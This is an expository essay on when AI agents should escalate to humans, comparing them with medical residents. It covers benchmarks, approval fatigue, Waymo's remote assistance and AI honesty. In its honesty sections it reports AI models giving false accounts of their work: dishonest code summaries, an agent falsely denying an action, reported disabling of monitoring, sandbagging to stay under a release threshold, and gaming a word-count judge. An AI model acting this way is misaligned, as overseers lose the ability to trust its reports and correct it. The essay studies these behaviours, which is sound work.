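Fear of being judged keeps some residents from calling for help. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by running code, searching records or sending messages. It has no career to protect, but it too must choose whether to go ahead, ask a person a question, or hand over the case. In tests published in 2026, agents often went ahead when they should have asked. Asking more often wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the people who answer have limited time and make mistakes of their own.

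### When asking is worth its cost

Chow's rule for declining to answer also works for asking a person, once it counts the person's own errors. Let p be the probability that the agent would act rightly, L the harm of an error, c the cost of asking (the person's time and any delay), and h the probability that the person gets it wrong. Asking costs c + hL on average, so the agent should act when

(1 − p)L < c + hL

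or, rearranged, when p is greater than 1 − c/L − h.

Suppose the loss from asking is a twentieth of the loss from an error, so that c = 0.05L. If the person is never wrong, the agent should act when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If the person is wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises to 0.08L and the threshold falls to 92%. At p = 93%, acting has an expected loss of 0.07L, so the agent should ask if the person is infallible but act if the person is wrong 3% of the time.

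The human can also be less accurate than the agent. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 75%, and an agent that is 85% likely to be right in every case should never ask. Acting alone, it would make 150 errors in 1,000 cases. Sending every case to the person as a precaution would produce 200 errors and require 1,000 calls.

I don't think this justifies cutting people out whenever an AI system has the better average, because what matters is the person's error rate on the case in question. A pharmacist may remember fewer drug interactions than an AI system and still be better at noticing that a patient on the phone sounds confused. Users nearly always know better than the agent what they want. The rule also leaves out accountability. A hospital may want a named doctor to make certain decisions even if the doctor errs more often.

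In practice, an agent can ask for help and get a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped near a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car asked the right question at the right moment, so a count of missed escalations would not include this case.

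Waymo's cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), but this car went ahead after the wrong answer. Handing over the whole case usually takes more of a person's time than answering one question, but it may lower h because the person can look at the whole scene.

### Learned rules for handing over

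To apply the rule, a system needs estimates of p and h for each case. In the late 2010s researchers began to train systems to make this comparison, an approach called learning to defer. They trained the classifier and its deferral rule together, so that the system could leave cases to a human expert when the expert handled them better. Developers later used similar methods to save money on language models by sending each question to a cheap model first and to an expensive one only if the first answer looked inadequate.

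Shaikh (2026) recounts this history in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* and asks when a model should hand over partway through an answer. For a model about to finish, the threshold for handing over is the same as in the rule above, written here as q − γ/L, where q is the helper's chance of being right and γ is the penalty for escalating. Earlier in the answer, the model must also weigh the penalty for continuing against the value of waiting for more evidence about whether it is on the right track.

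The main theoretical result limits the loss that bad confidence estimates can cause. If the model escalates at the point where acting and escalating have equal expected losses, the extra loss per case is at most L times the average gap between its estimated and true chances of being right. An average gap of 10 percentage points could therefore add a loss of up to 0.1L per case, twice the loss from asking in the example above. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% to 37% of cases, because nothing in the data marked these cases as needing help.

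The theory has had only one small test on real models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 257 programming tasks and could pass them to a related model with 7 billion. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model passed on 37% of the tasks, the pair solved 74.7%. The test used a fixed threshold, so it didn't check the more elaborate schedule that Shaikh derived. The helper was also a model, not a person.

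Its most useful finding is that the larger model, acting as the helper, failed 19% of all the tasks but 44% of those the small model had failed. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so a developer who estimates h from a supervisor's average record will overestimate how much escalation helps.

### Thresholds that vary from model to model

Most agents run on general language models that nobody has given an explicit threshold for when to act. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds that eight such models appeared to use. In the main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

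Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. The researchers varied this figure to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time.

GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had fitted thresholds above 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Size didn't predict the threshold, and models from the same developer differed by up to 38 percentage points. A company that replaced one model with another from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

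None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify how bad an error would be. But if an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the right threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many cases it should escalate, and GPT-5-nano would do the reverse.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. Its overall averages hide both errors, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%.

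Models made better choices when told how serious an error would be, especially when they could also reason at greater length. The table shows how often two models made the right choice at the 75% threshold.

| What the prompt and settings included | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy figure and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
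| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B further (fine-tuned it) on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film data, which it had not seen in training.

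This is a clear improvement on Moon's small models, which barely followed a threshold even when told their chance of being right. But the training taught the model to do the calculation, not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the accuracy figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. At the four-to-one cost ratio it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, not much better than chance. Ordinary code could do the same calculation, but estimating p would still be the hard part.

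The study also assumes that the human is always right. That is reasonable for a viewer asked about their own taste in films. But a hotel manager can't know whether a guest will cancel, so escalation would achieve less on the hotel data than the scores imply.

### Finding the gap partway through

An agent can have a correct rule for asking and still never apply it, because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They started from tasks that leading models could usually solve and put three to five gaps in each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions between two instructions. For example, one task was to find the number of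 "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, with no definition of "quick".

The agent could question a simulated human, played by a language model that had the missing information. The model answered only questions about that information and replied "irrelevant question" to any others. The researchers also checked that agents could almost never solve the tasks by guessing.

Many of the gaps became visible only after work began. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 11% of the gaps when it had only the description of a database task, and 61% when it could also explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of the gaps.

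When given all the information, the four main models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

Trinh and colleagues score the asking itself with a measure called Ask-F1. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, precision is the share of its questions that were aimed at a gap, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

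If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%. Its score is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 15%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. The results below include two models added after the main experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
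|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 had more than twice the recall of GPT-5.4 with no loss of precision, so this ability can improve quickly from one version to the next. The table doesn't include the stronger models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

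The fall in solved tasks overstates how poorly the agents asked for help, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and solved 39% of the tasks. Real work can also fail because of one wrong assumption, but a person can often correct the assumption afterwards and keep the rest.

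The models failed in different ways. The two older GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly worked from false beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documentation stated that it did not exist in the database. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 9 of 20 database failures in which the agent had pursued the wrong goal or knowingly submitted bad work. It still happened in 8 of 20 when the agent could have asked for help. The numbers are small and another language model classified the failures, but the results suggest that agents, like residents, can notice they are stuck and still not ask for help.

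Ask-F1 is a limited guide to deployment because it doesn't account for how much harm an error does or how much a question burdens the user. An agent that books restaurants and one that prescribes drugs would get the same score for the same behaviour. Every task also contains something to ask about, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would refrain from asking when the instructions were complete.

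### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question aimed at a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it gained up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found.

These numbers determine how likely a question must be to hit a gap to justify interrupting a person. Counting only the points per question, asking raises the expected score when that chance is above 25%, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. If the task has four gaps, finding another one also adds 0.25 to the final bonus, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. A developer who considered interruptions a bigger problem could raise the penalty, and the same method should then produce an agent that asks less.

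After training on 120 tasks in one field, the model improved in recall, precision and tasks solved on 30 new tasks in that field. It also improved in the other field, but by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than a list of things to ask about in databases. The transfer between fields supports this conclusion, but with 30 test tasks, a gain of ten percentage points is only three tasks. The model may also have learned to assume that something is hidden in every task, which was true throughout its training but wouldn't be in real use.

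Anthropic states in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It describes recognising uncertainty and acting on it as a safety property that complements outside controls, such as limits on what an agent can access.

In the report's sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

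| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops involve no judgement, since an agent without a password can't continue however confident it is. Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out, someone would have to check the cases where it carried on, just as a supervisor has to review the cases a resident handled without calling.

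### When people approve without looking

Many agents also ask permission before individual actions, whether or not they are uncertain. This lets a person see every step, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it wears users down. They have to judge a rapid stream of technical requests while doing their own work, and after enough requests they stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

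Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most were presumably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

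The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automated check. But even if real users were several times as alert, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

An approval request needs a slightly different calculation from an open question, because the person can only prevent harm by saying no. If the person stops a share s of dangerous actions, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)sL is greater than c. With c = 0.05L and a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. With a reviewer who stops 13.6%, it should ask only above 37%, and with one who stops 5%, asking is never worth the cost. (A click costs far less than a twentieth of a deleted database, so some requests would still be worthwhile.)

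A reviewer's alertness depends partly on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect for coding agents and finds that safety peaks when the agent escalates only some of its actions. For example, suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. If the agent escalates the 100 that look riskiest, including 16 dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who catches three-quarters of those 16 will stop 12. If it escalates all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches a quarter of the 20 dangerous ones will stop 5. The paper's results come from a model, not a study of people, so developers can't use them to determine where the peak lies.

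Asking less often also carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. A reviewer who sees three cases a week may be alert for each one but no longer have the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures including rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep doing some of the work themselves. They base their argument on earlier research and do not test these measures together.

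### Many agents, few people

How worthwhile it is to ask also depends on who else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that rely on the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent could ask, search existing records for the answer, or work on parts of the task that didn't need it.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking a person earlier, because it loses nothing while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But the best order for the person to answer in depends on all the waiting questions, so agents can't set their own priorities separately. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard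 rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model leaves out fatigue.

Companies can also adjust the threshold when they are short of staff. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can do this with its AI customer-service agents. This is reasonable by the cost rule, since c rises when people are busy. But it also resembles the "fake trust" of the Saudi supervisors who let residents work alone because too many patients were waiting. The agent's answers are no better on a busy day, so more errors will reach customers if it escalates less often.

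On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

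According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times about the stalled cars and once waited 53 minutes.

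Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the cars all became uncertain at the same time for the same reason, which hardly ever happens to a hospital's residents. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can handle those 100 questions an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company gets 6,000 questions an hour and needs 100 people to answer them.

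Waiting was also harmful, because a car that stops at a junction blocks it, whereas a chatbot that gives no answer leaves the user where they were. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

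Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes safety depend more on the cars' own decisions. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a system for prioritising problems, but it declined to say how many remote workers it has per car or when it would have more capacity to respond. The city therefore can't work out how large a surge the company could handle next time.

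## Honesty about uncertainty and about work done

A supervisor who takes a trainee's call at night usually has to reason from the trainee's account, and the same is true of a person answering an agent's question. A trainee who recognises a limit and asks for help can still undo the benefit by giving an untruthful account.

If trainee B's made-up information misled the supervisor in about 18 of every 100 calls, B would be no safer than trainee A, who never calls. The number of calls B made would not reveal this problem.

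### What trainees say they would hide

*Lying to each other* (Green, Farber and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 survey of all 330 internal medicine residents at four teaching hospitals, of whom 67% responded. The residents read short scenarios and said how likely they were to deceive another doctor. Of those who responded, 14% said they would probably make up a laboratory value for an attending, 5% would lie about checking a patient's stool for blood to cover up a mistake, and 36% would use deception to avoid swapping a night on call.

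Residents reported these intentions on a confidential survey, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The survey also used two versions of each scenario, and small changes in the details sometimes altered the answers. Still, a supervisor with seven residents would on average have one who was willing to invent a result, so the Chicago attendings who looked up haemoglobin values before the morning round had some reason to check.

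*The relationship between clinical dishonesty and perceived clinical stress among nursing students* reports that 352 of 395 students in Iran (89%) admitted at least one dishonest act in the previous semester. That figure overstates the problem, because the most common act was discussing patients in public or with outsiders. But the second most common was recording vital signs that the student had not taken or did not remember accurately. The least common was giving a wrong drug without reporting it.

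Many fabrications probably start with a small omission. *Descriptors for unprofessional behaviours of medical students*, a systematic review, describes students who made up data because they had forgotten to order a test or had left out part of an examination. Students who admit they forgot lose some standing, which they can avoid by reporting a normal result as long as nobody checks.

Suppose a resident who admits the omission faces a social penalty of 8, the figure used earlier for an awkward call, and the supervisor catches one invented result in 20. A purely self-interested resident will invent the result unless the penalty for getting caught exceeds 160. If the supervisor catches half of all invented results, the penalty only has to exceed 16. A supervisor can therefore discourage invention without severe punishment, by checking more often or by reacting more mildly to "I forgot".

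Residents mostly give kinder reasons for deceiving people. *To lie or not to lie*, another survey, found that only 4.2% of residents willing to lie gave self-serving reasons, though people tend to describe their own motives generously. While 90.3% would tell the truth about medical errors, 40.9% would not reveal a near miss, because they thought it made no difference to the patient's health. Near misses matter a great deal to a supervisor deciding about autonomy, since they show where a resident's limits are before anyone gets hurt.

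Trainees may also learn misreporting from their seniors. *Are surgeons and anesthesiologists lying to each other or gaming the system?*, an American survey reporting pilot data, found that 36% of anaesthesiologists and 8% of surgeons had seen their teachers misrepresent the truth during training. The teachers seemed to do this mostly to get what they thought was best for the patient. A resident who picks up this habit may see it as part of looking after patients and never as dishonesty.

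### Why one invention can outweigh many errors

Every resident makes mistakes, so a supervisor can learn little about a resident from one mistake. Inventing findings is rarer, and probably more concentrated in certain people.

Suppose 90 of 100 residents are competent and make errors in 5% of cases, and the other 10 are weak and make errors in 10%. After seeing one error, a supervisor should raise the estimated chance that the resident is weak from 10% to 18%. Now suppose 90 residents invent one finding in 1,000, and the other 10 invent one in 20. After catching one invented finding, the supervisor should raise the estimated chance that the resident is one of those 10 from 10% to 85%.

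A supervisor who learns that a resident has falsely reported a finding has to doubt everything else the resident has reported, including findings that nobody can check any more. If the resident reports 30 findings a day and each takes two minutes to confirm, checking one day's findings takes an hour. By contrast, after an ordinary error with a chest drain, the supervisor only needs to watch the resident's next few chest drains. A law student who falsely says they checked a filing deadline creates the same problem for the principal, who has to recheck every other deadline in the student's files.

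The result depends on how much of the inventing a few residents do. If the 90 ordinary residents invented one finding in 100 instead of one in 1,000, one detected invention would raise the chance that a resident is a habitual inventor to only 36%. Green's finding that circumstances affect deception gives some support to this lower estimate. On a ward where almost anyone would invent a result to avoid humiliation, an invention is better evidence about the ward than about the resident. Surveys of what residents would do can't settle how much of the inventing a few of them do, and they don't show how supervisors react when they catch someone.

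### Matching words to confidence

An AI system can mislead a supervisor by sounding surer than it is, by claiming to have done a check it never did, or by later misreporting what it did. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and the remedies differ.

Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It answers 1987 six times and some other year four times, and sounds certain every time. Its confidence in 1987 is about 60%, so a flat assertion overstates it by 40 percentage points. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) measured this gap and found that nearly all the models it tested answered decisively even when they were quite unsure. Prompting the models to express doubt produced some hedges, but these didn't match the answers the models were unsure about, so they gave readers little help in deciding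 which answers to doubt.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that developers aim for "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each answer matches the model's confidence in it. They regard this as a form of honesty and compare it to how people trust a doctor who separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

Part of their case for hedging is that a model that declines to answer when unsure withholds many right answers. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to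 withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. Out of 100 questions, that is about 39 of the 75 it had right. A model that hedged could give all 75 and mark the doubtful ones.

Expressing uncertainty helps a doctor who reads the answer and can look it up. It helps much less when a system acts alone, since a pharmacy either dispenses a drug or doesn't. Such a system has to act on its doubt, for example by searching or asking a human, so Yona and colleagues want agents to use their uncertainty to decide when to look things up and what to trust.

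Faithful wording also doesn't guarantee a true answer, because a model can be consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes, and only better knowledge can reduce them.

Training can improve the match between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence it has. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took a model's own answers, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change how the model expressed its answers without changing which answers it gave. But such training data capture what the model knew at one moment, so if later training teaches it a bridge's opening date, an old hedge about that date becomes false. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, which would look like self-knowledge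 even though the hedging didn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Saying what the model doesn't believe

A model that is sure of a fact may still state the opposite when someone gives it a reason to. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this that separates honesty from accuracy. They first ask the model a neutral question three times, often along with related questions, and treat its consistent answer as its belief. Then they pressure the model to say something false, for example in a press statement, and compare what it says with that belief.

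One of their examples is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The 4% figure below is made up to show how the scoring works.

| Answer to the neutral question | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No |

Accuracy here describes the belief, so the model in the last row is dishonest even though it ends up stating the right figure.

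In early 2025, leading models lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a developer couldn't assume that a more accurate model would also be more honest.

Some developers have since done much better, but others have not. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's figures from April 2026, gives honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 88.3% and Code World Model at around 45%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post, reports that most of the seven newer models it covers were still on or below the old trend line, while two were far more honest than the trend predicted.

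That split suggests that honesty depends heavily on how developers train their models. Researchers can also change it directly by adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%.

A model with a high score may still not tell a supervisor what they need to know. The score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so it also counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief in the model's favour. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard puts such cases at roughly 25% to 35% of the total. A model that told the truth in 60 cases, evaded in 30 and lied in 10 would score 90%. An evasive answer may be harmless in a press statement, but it does not help a supervisor who asks whether a resident examined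 the abdomen.

The benchmark also covers explicit falsehoods but not omissions. Much of the pressure comes from the prompt, so it mostly tests whether a model will mislead people on someone else's behalf. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won a social deduction game by deceiving other players, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and a model that is good at deception in a game may still be honest outside it.

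### Claims about checks and finished work

Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrates why supervisors need separate evidence about a model's reports of its work. It scored 89.1% for honesty on MASK, but Digital Applied (2026) reports a 65.2% rate of dishonest code summaries for the same model, citing the system card (the document on a model's tests) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The rate for the newer generation was 4.6%.

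This large improvement is likely to change how people use the summaries. An engineer who reads 20 a day would see about 13 dishonest ones at the old rate and would soon stop relying on the summaries. At the new rate, the engineer would see about one a day and might stop checking, though that is still enough to cause trouble.

According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which draws on the same system card, Anthropic also documented recurring failures from 886 sessions of everyday internal work. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. This closely resembles the student who writes down a pulse without taking it, although an agent can't share the student's motive of avoiding a walk down the ward.

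A model can be rightly confident that its code works and still falsely report that it ran the tests, so better expression of uncertainty won't prevent false reports about work done. The reader of such a report loses a safeguard without knowing it, because test results are supposed to be evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Training models to confess

Agents can also give false accounts of what they have already done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action. The company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

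OpenAI had by then published a method that might help with such cases. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer.

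This removes the penalty that keeps some residents quiet and made British trainees wary of writing honest reflections. But a model that cheats and admits it also keeps the reward for cheating. A hospital that treated residents this way would hear about more shortcuts but do little to discourage them. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI defines it, this figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. The same 4.4% could mean that the model misbehaved in half of all cases and failed to confess about one time in 11, or that it misbehaved in one case in ten and failed to confess nearly half the time.

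In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might learn to confess honestly even when it can fool the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false one.

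In an experiment that supports this, a model was asked for sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words and graded by a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which fooled the judge, but in its confession it admitted that the counts were wrong. Over training, its main answers became less accurate, while it came to confess in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply.

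The argument is weaker when the model has nothing to show that a judge can easily check. A judge can verify "I faked the word count" by counting the words in one sentence, but it has to check the whole answer to verify "I have nothing to report". A more capable model that could predict which omissions would go unnoticed might get as much reward by staying silent.

The follow-up work also found that confessions can leave out the reason for a failure. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, training seemed to make confessions worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below a score that would have blocked its release. Barak and colleagues class these cases as borderline. A supervisor needs to know the reason, because a resident who can't do a procedure needs teaching, while one who pretends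 they can't needs a different conversation. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

A model can't confess to errors it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Yona and colleagues interpret the research as showing that confession training doesn't carry over to invented facts, because the model has no internal sign that they are wrong. Confessions are therefore most useful for shortcuts the model knows it took, and supervisors need other checks to catch sincere mistakes.

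Other work gives some reason to hope that honesty about small things spreads to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, which made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. But models can also confess falsely, as in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), where a control model with no planted objective produced a specific, sinister-sounding "confession" whose details came largely from the wording of the question.

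### Whether "lying" is the right word

OpenAI wrote that its agent had "falsely claimed" something, while TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) used the word "lied" in its headline. Under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, a speaker lies only if they say something that contradicts their belief and intend the listener to accept it. A false denial alone doesn't show that either condition was met. The agent might have retained the information that it had acted and denied it anyway, or it might have lost that information and produced a plausible answer about its past.

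Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models have beliefs in the human sense, and avoid it by using a model's consistent answers as a substitute for its beliefs. They have some support for this, since GPT-4o's replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases when they asked it afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true. Intention is harder to establish, and they build it into the scenarios without testing for it separately.

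I think "lying" is a reasonable word when a model gives one answer under neutral questioning and the opposite under pressure, as long as nobody takes it to imply guilt or a wish to harm. For a single false claim about finished work, "false report" is safer until someone knows what information the model had. Developers need to find out, because a model that contradicts information it has needs different training from one that keeps poor track of its actions.

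A supervisor deciding what to do with a report needs a record that the reporter didn't write. Suppose that 46 of 1,000 summaries of an agent's work are false. Rechecking 100 at random would find about five of them. Comparing all 1,000 with an automatic log of the agent's actions could find every case where the agent claimed to have run a test it hadn't run, whether or not anyone would call that a lie. A supervisor can check a medical resident's haemoglobin values against the laboratory computer in the same way. But no log records whether the resident pressed on the patient's abdomen, so the supervisor has to trust the resident or examine the patient again.

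## Utah's AI prescription renewals: escalation as a term of autonomy

Since December 2025, an AI system made by the New York company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests from patients in Utah. Doctors check its decisions, but they rely mainly on the information it has gathered. The state's agreement with the company specifies when the AI must pass a case to a doctor. It also requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, both when it approves a renewal and when it doesn't.

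Utah has licensed the AI only in a loose sense. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says this amounts to giving "something that is not human a medical license".

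The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI decided, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A resident's supervisor is responsible for the result, but here most of that responsibility falls on the company, which patients can still sue.

### From request to renewal

| Step | What happens | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
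| Identity | An outside company verifies who the patient is | The patient gets an email address for technical support |
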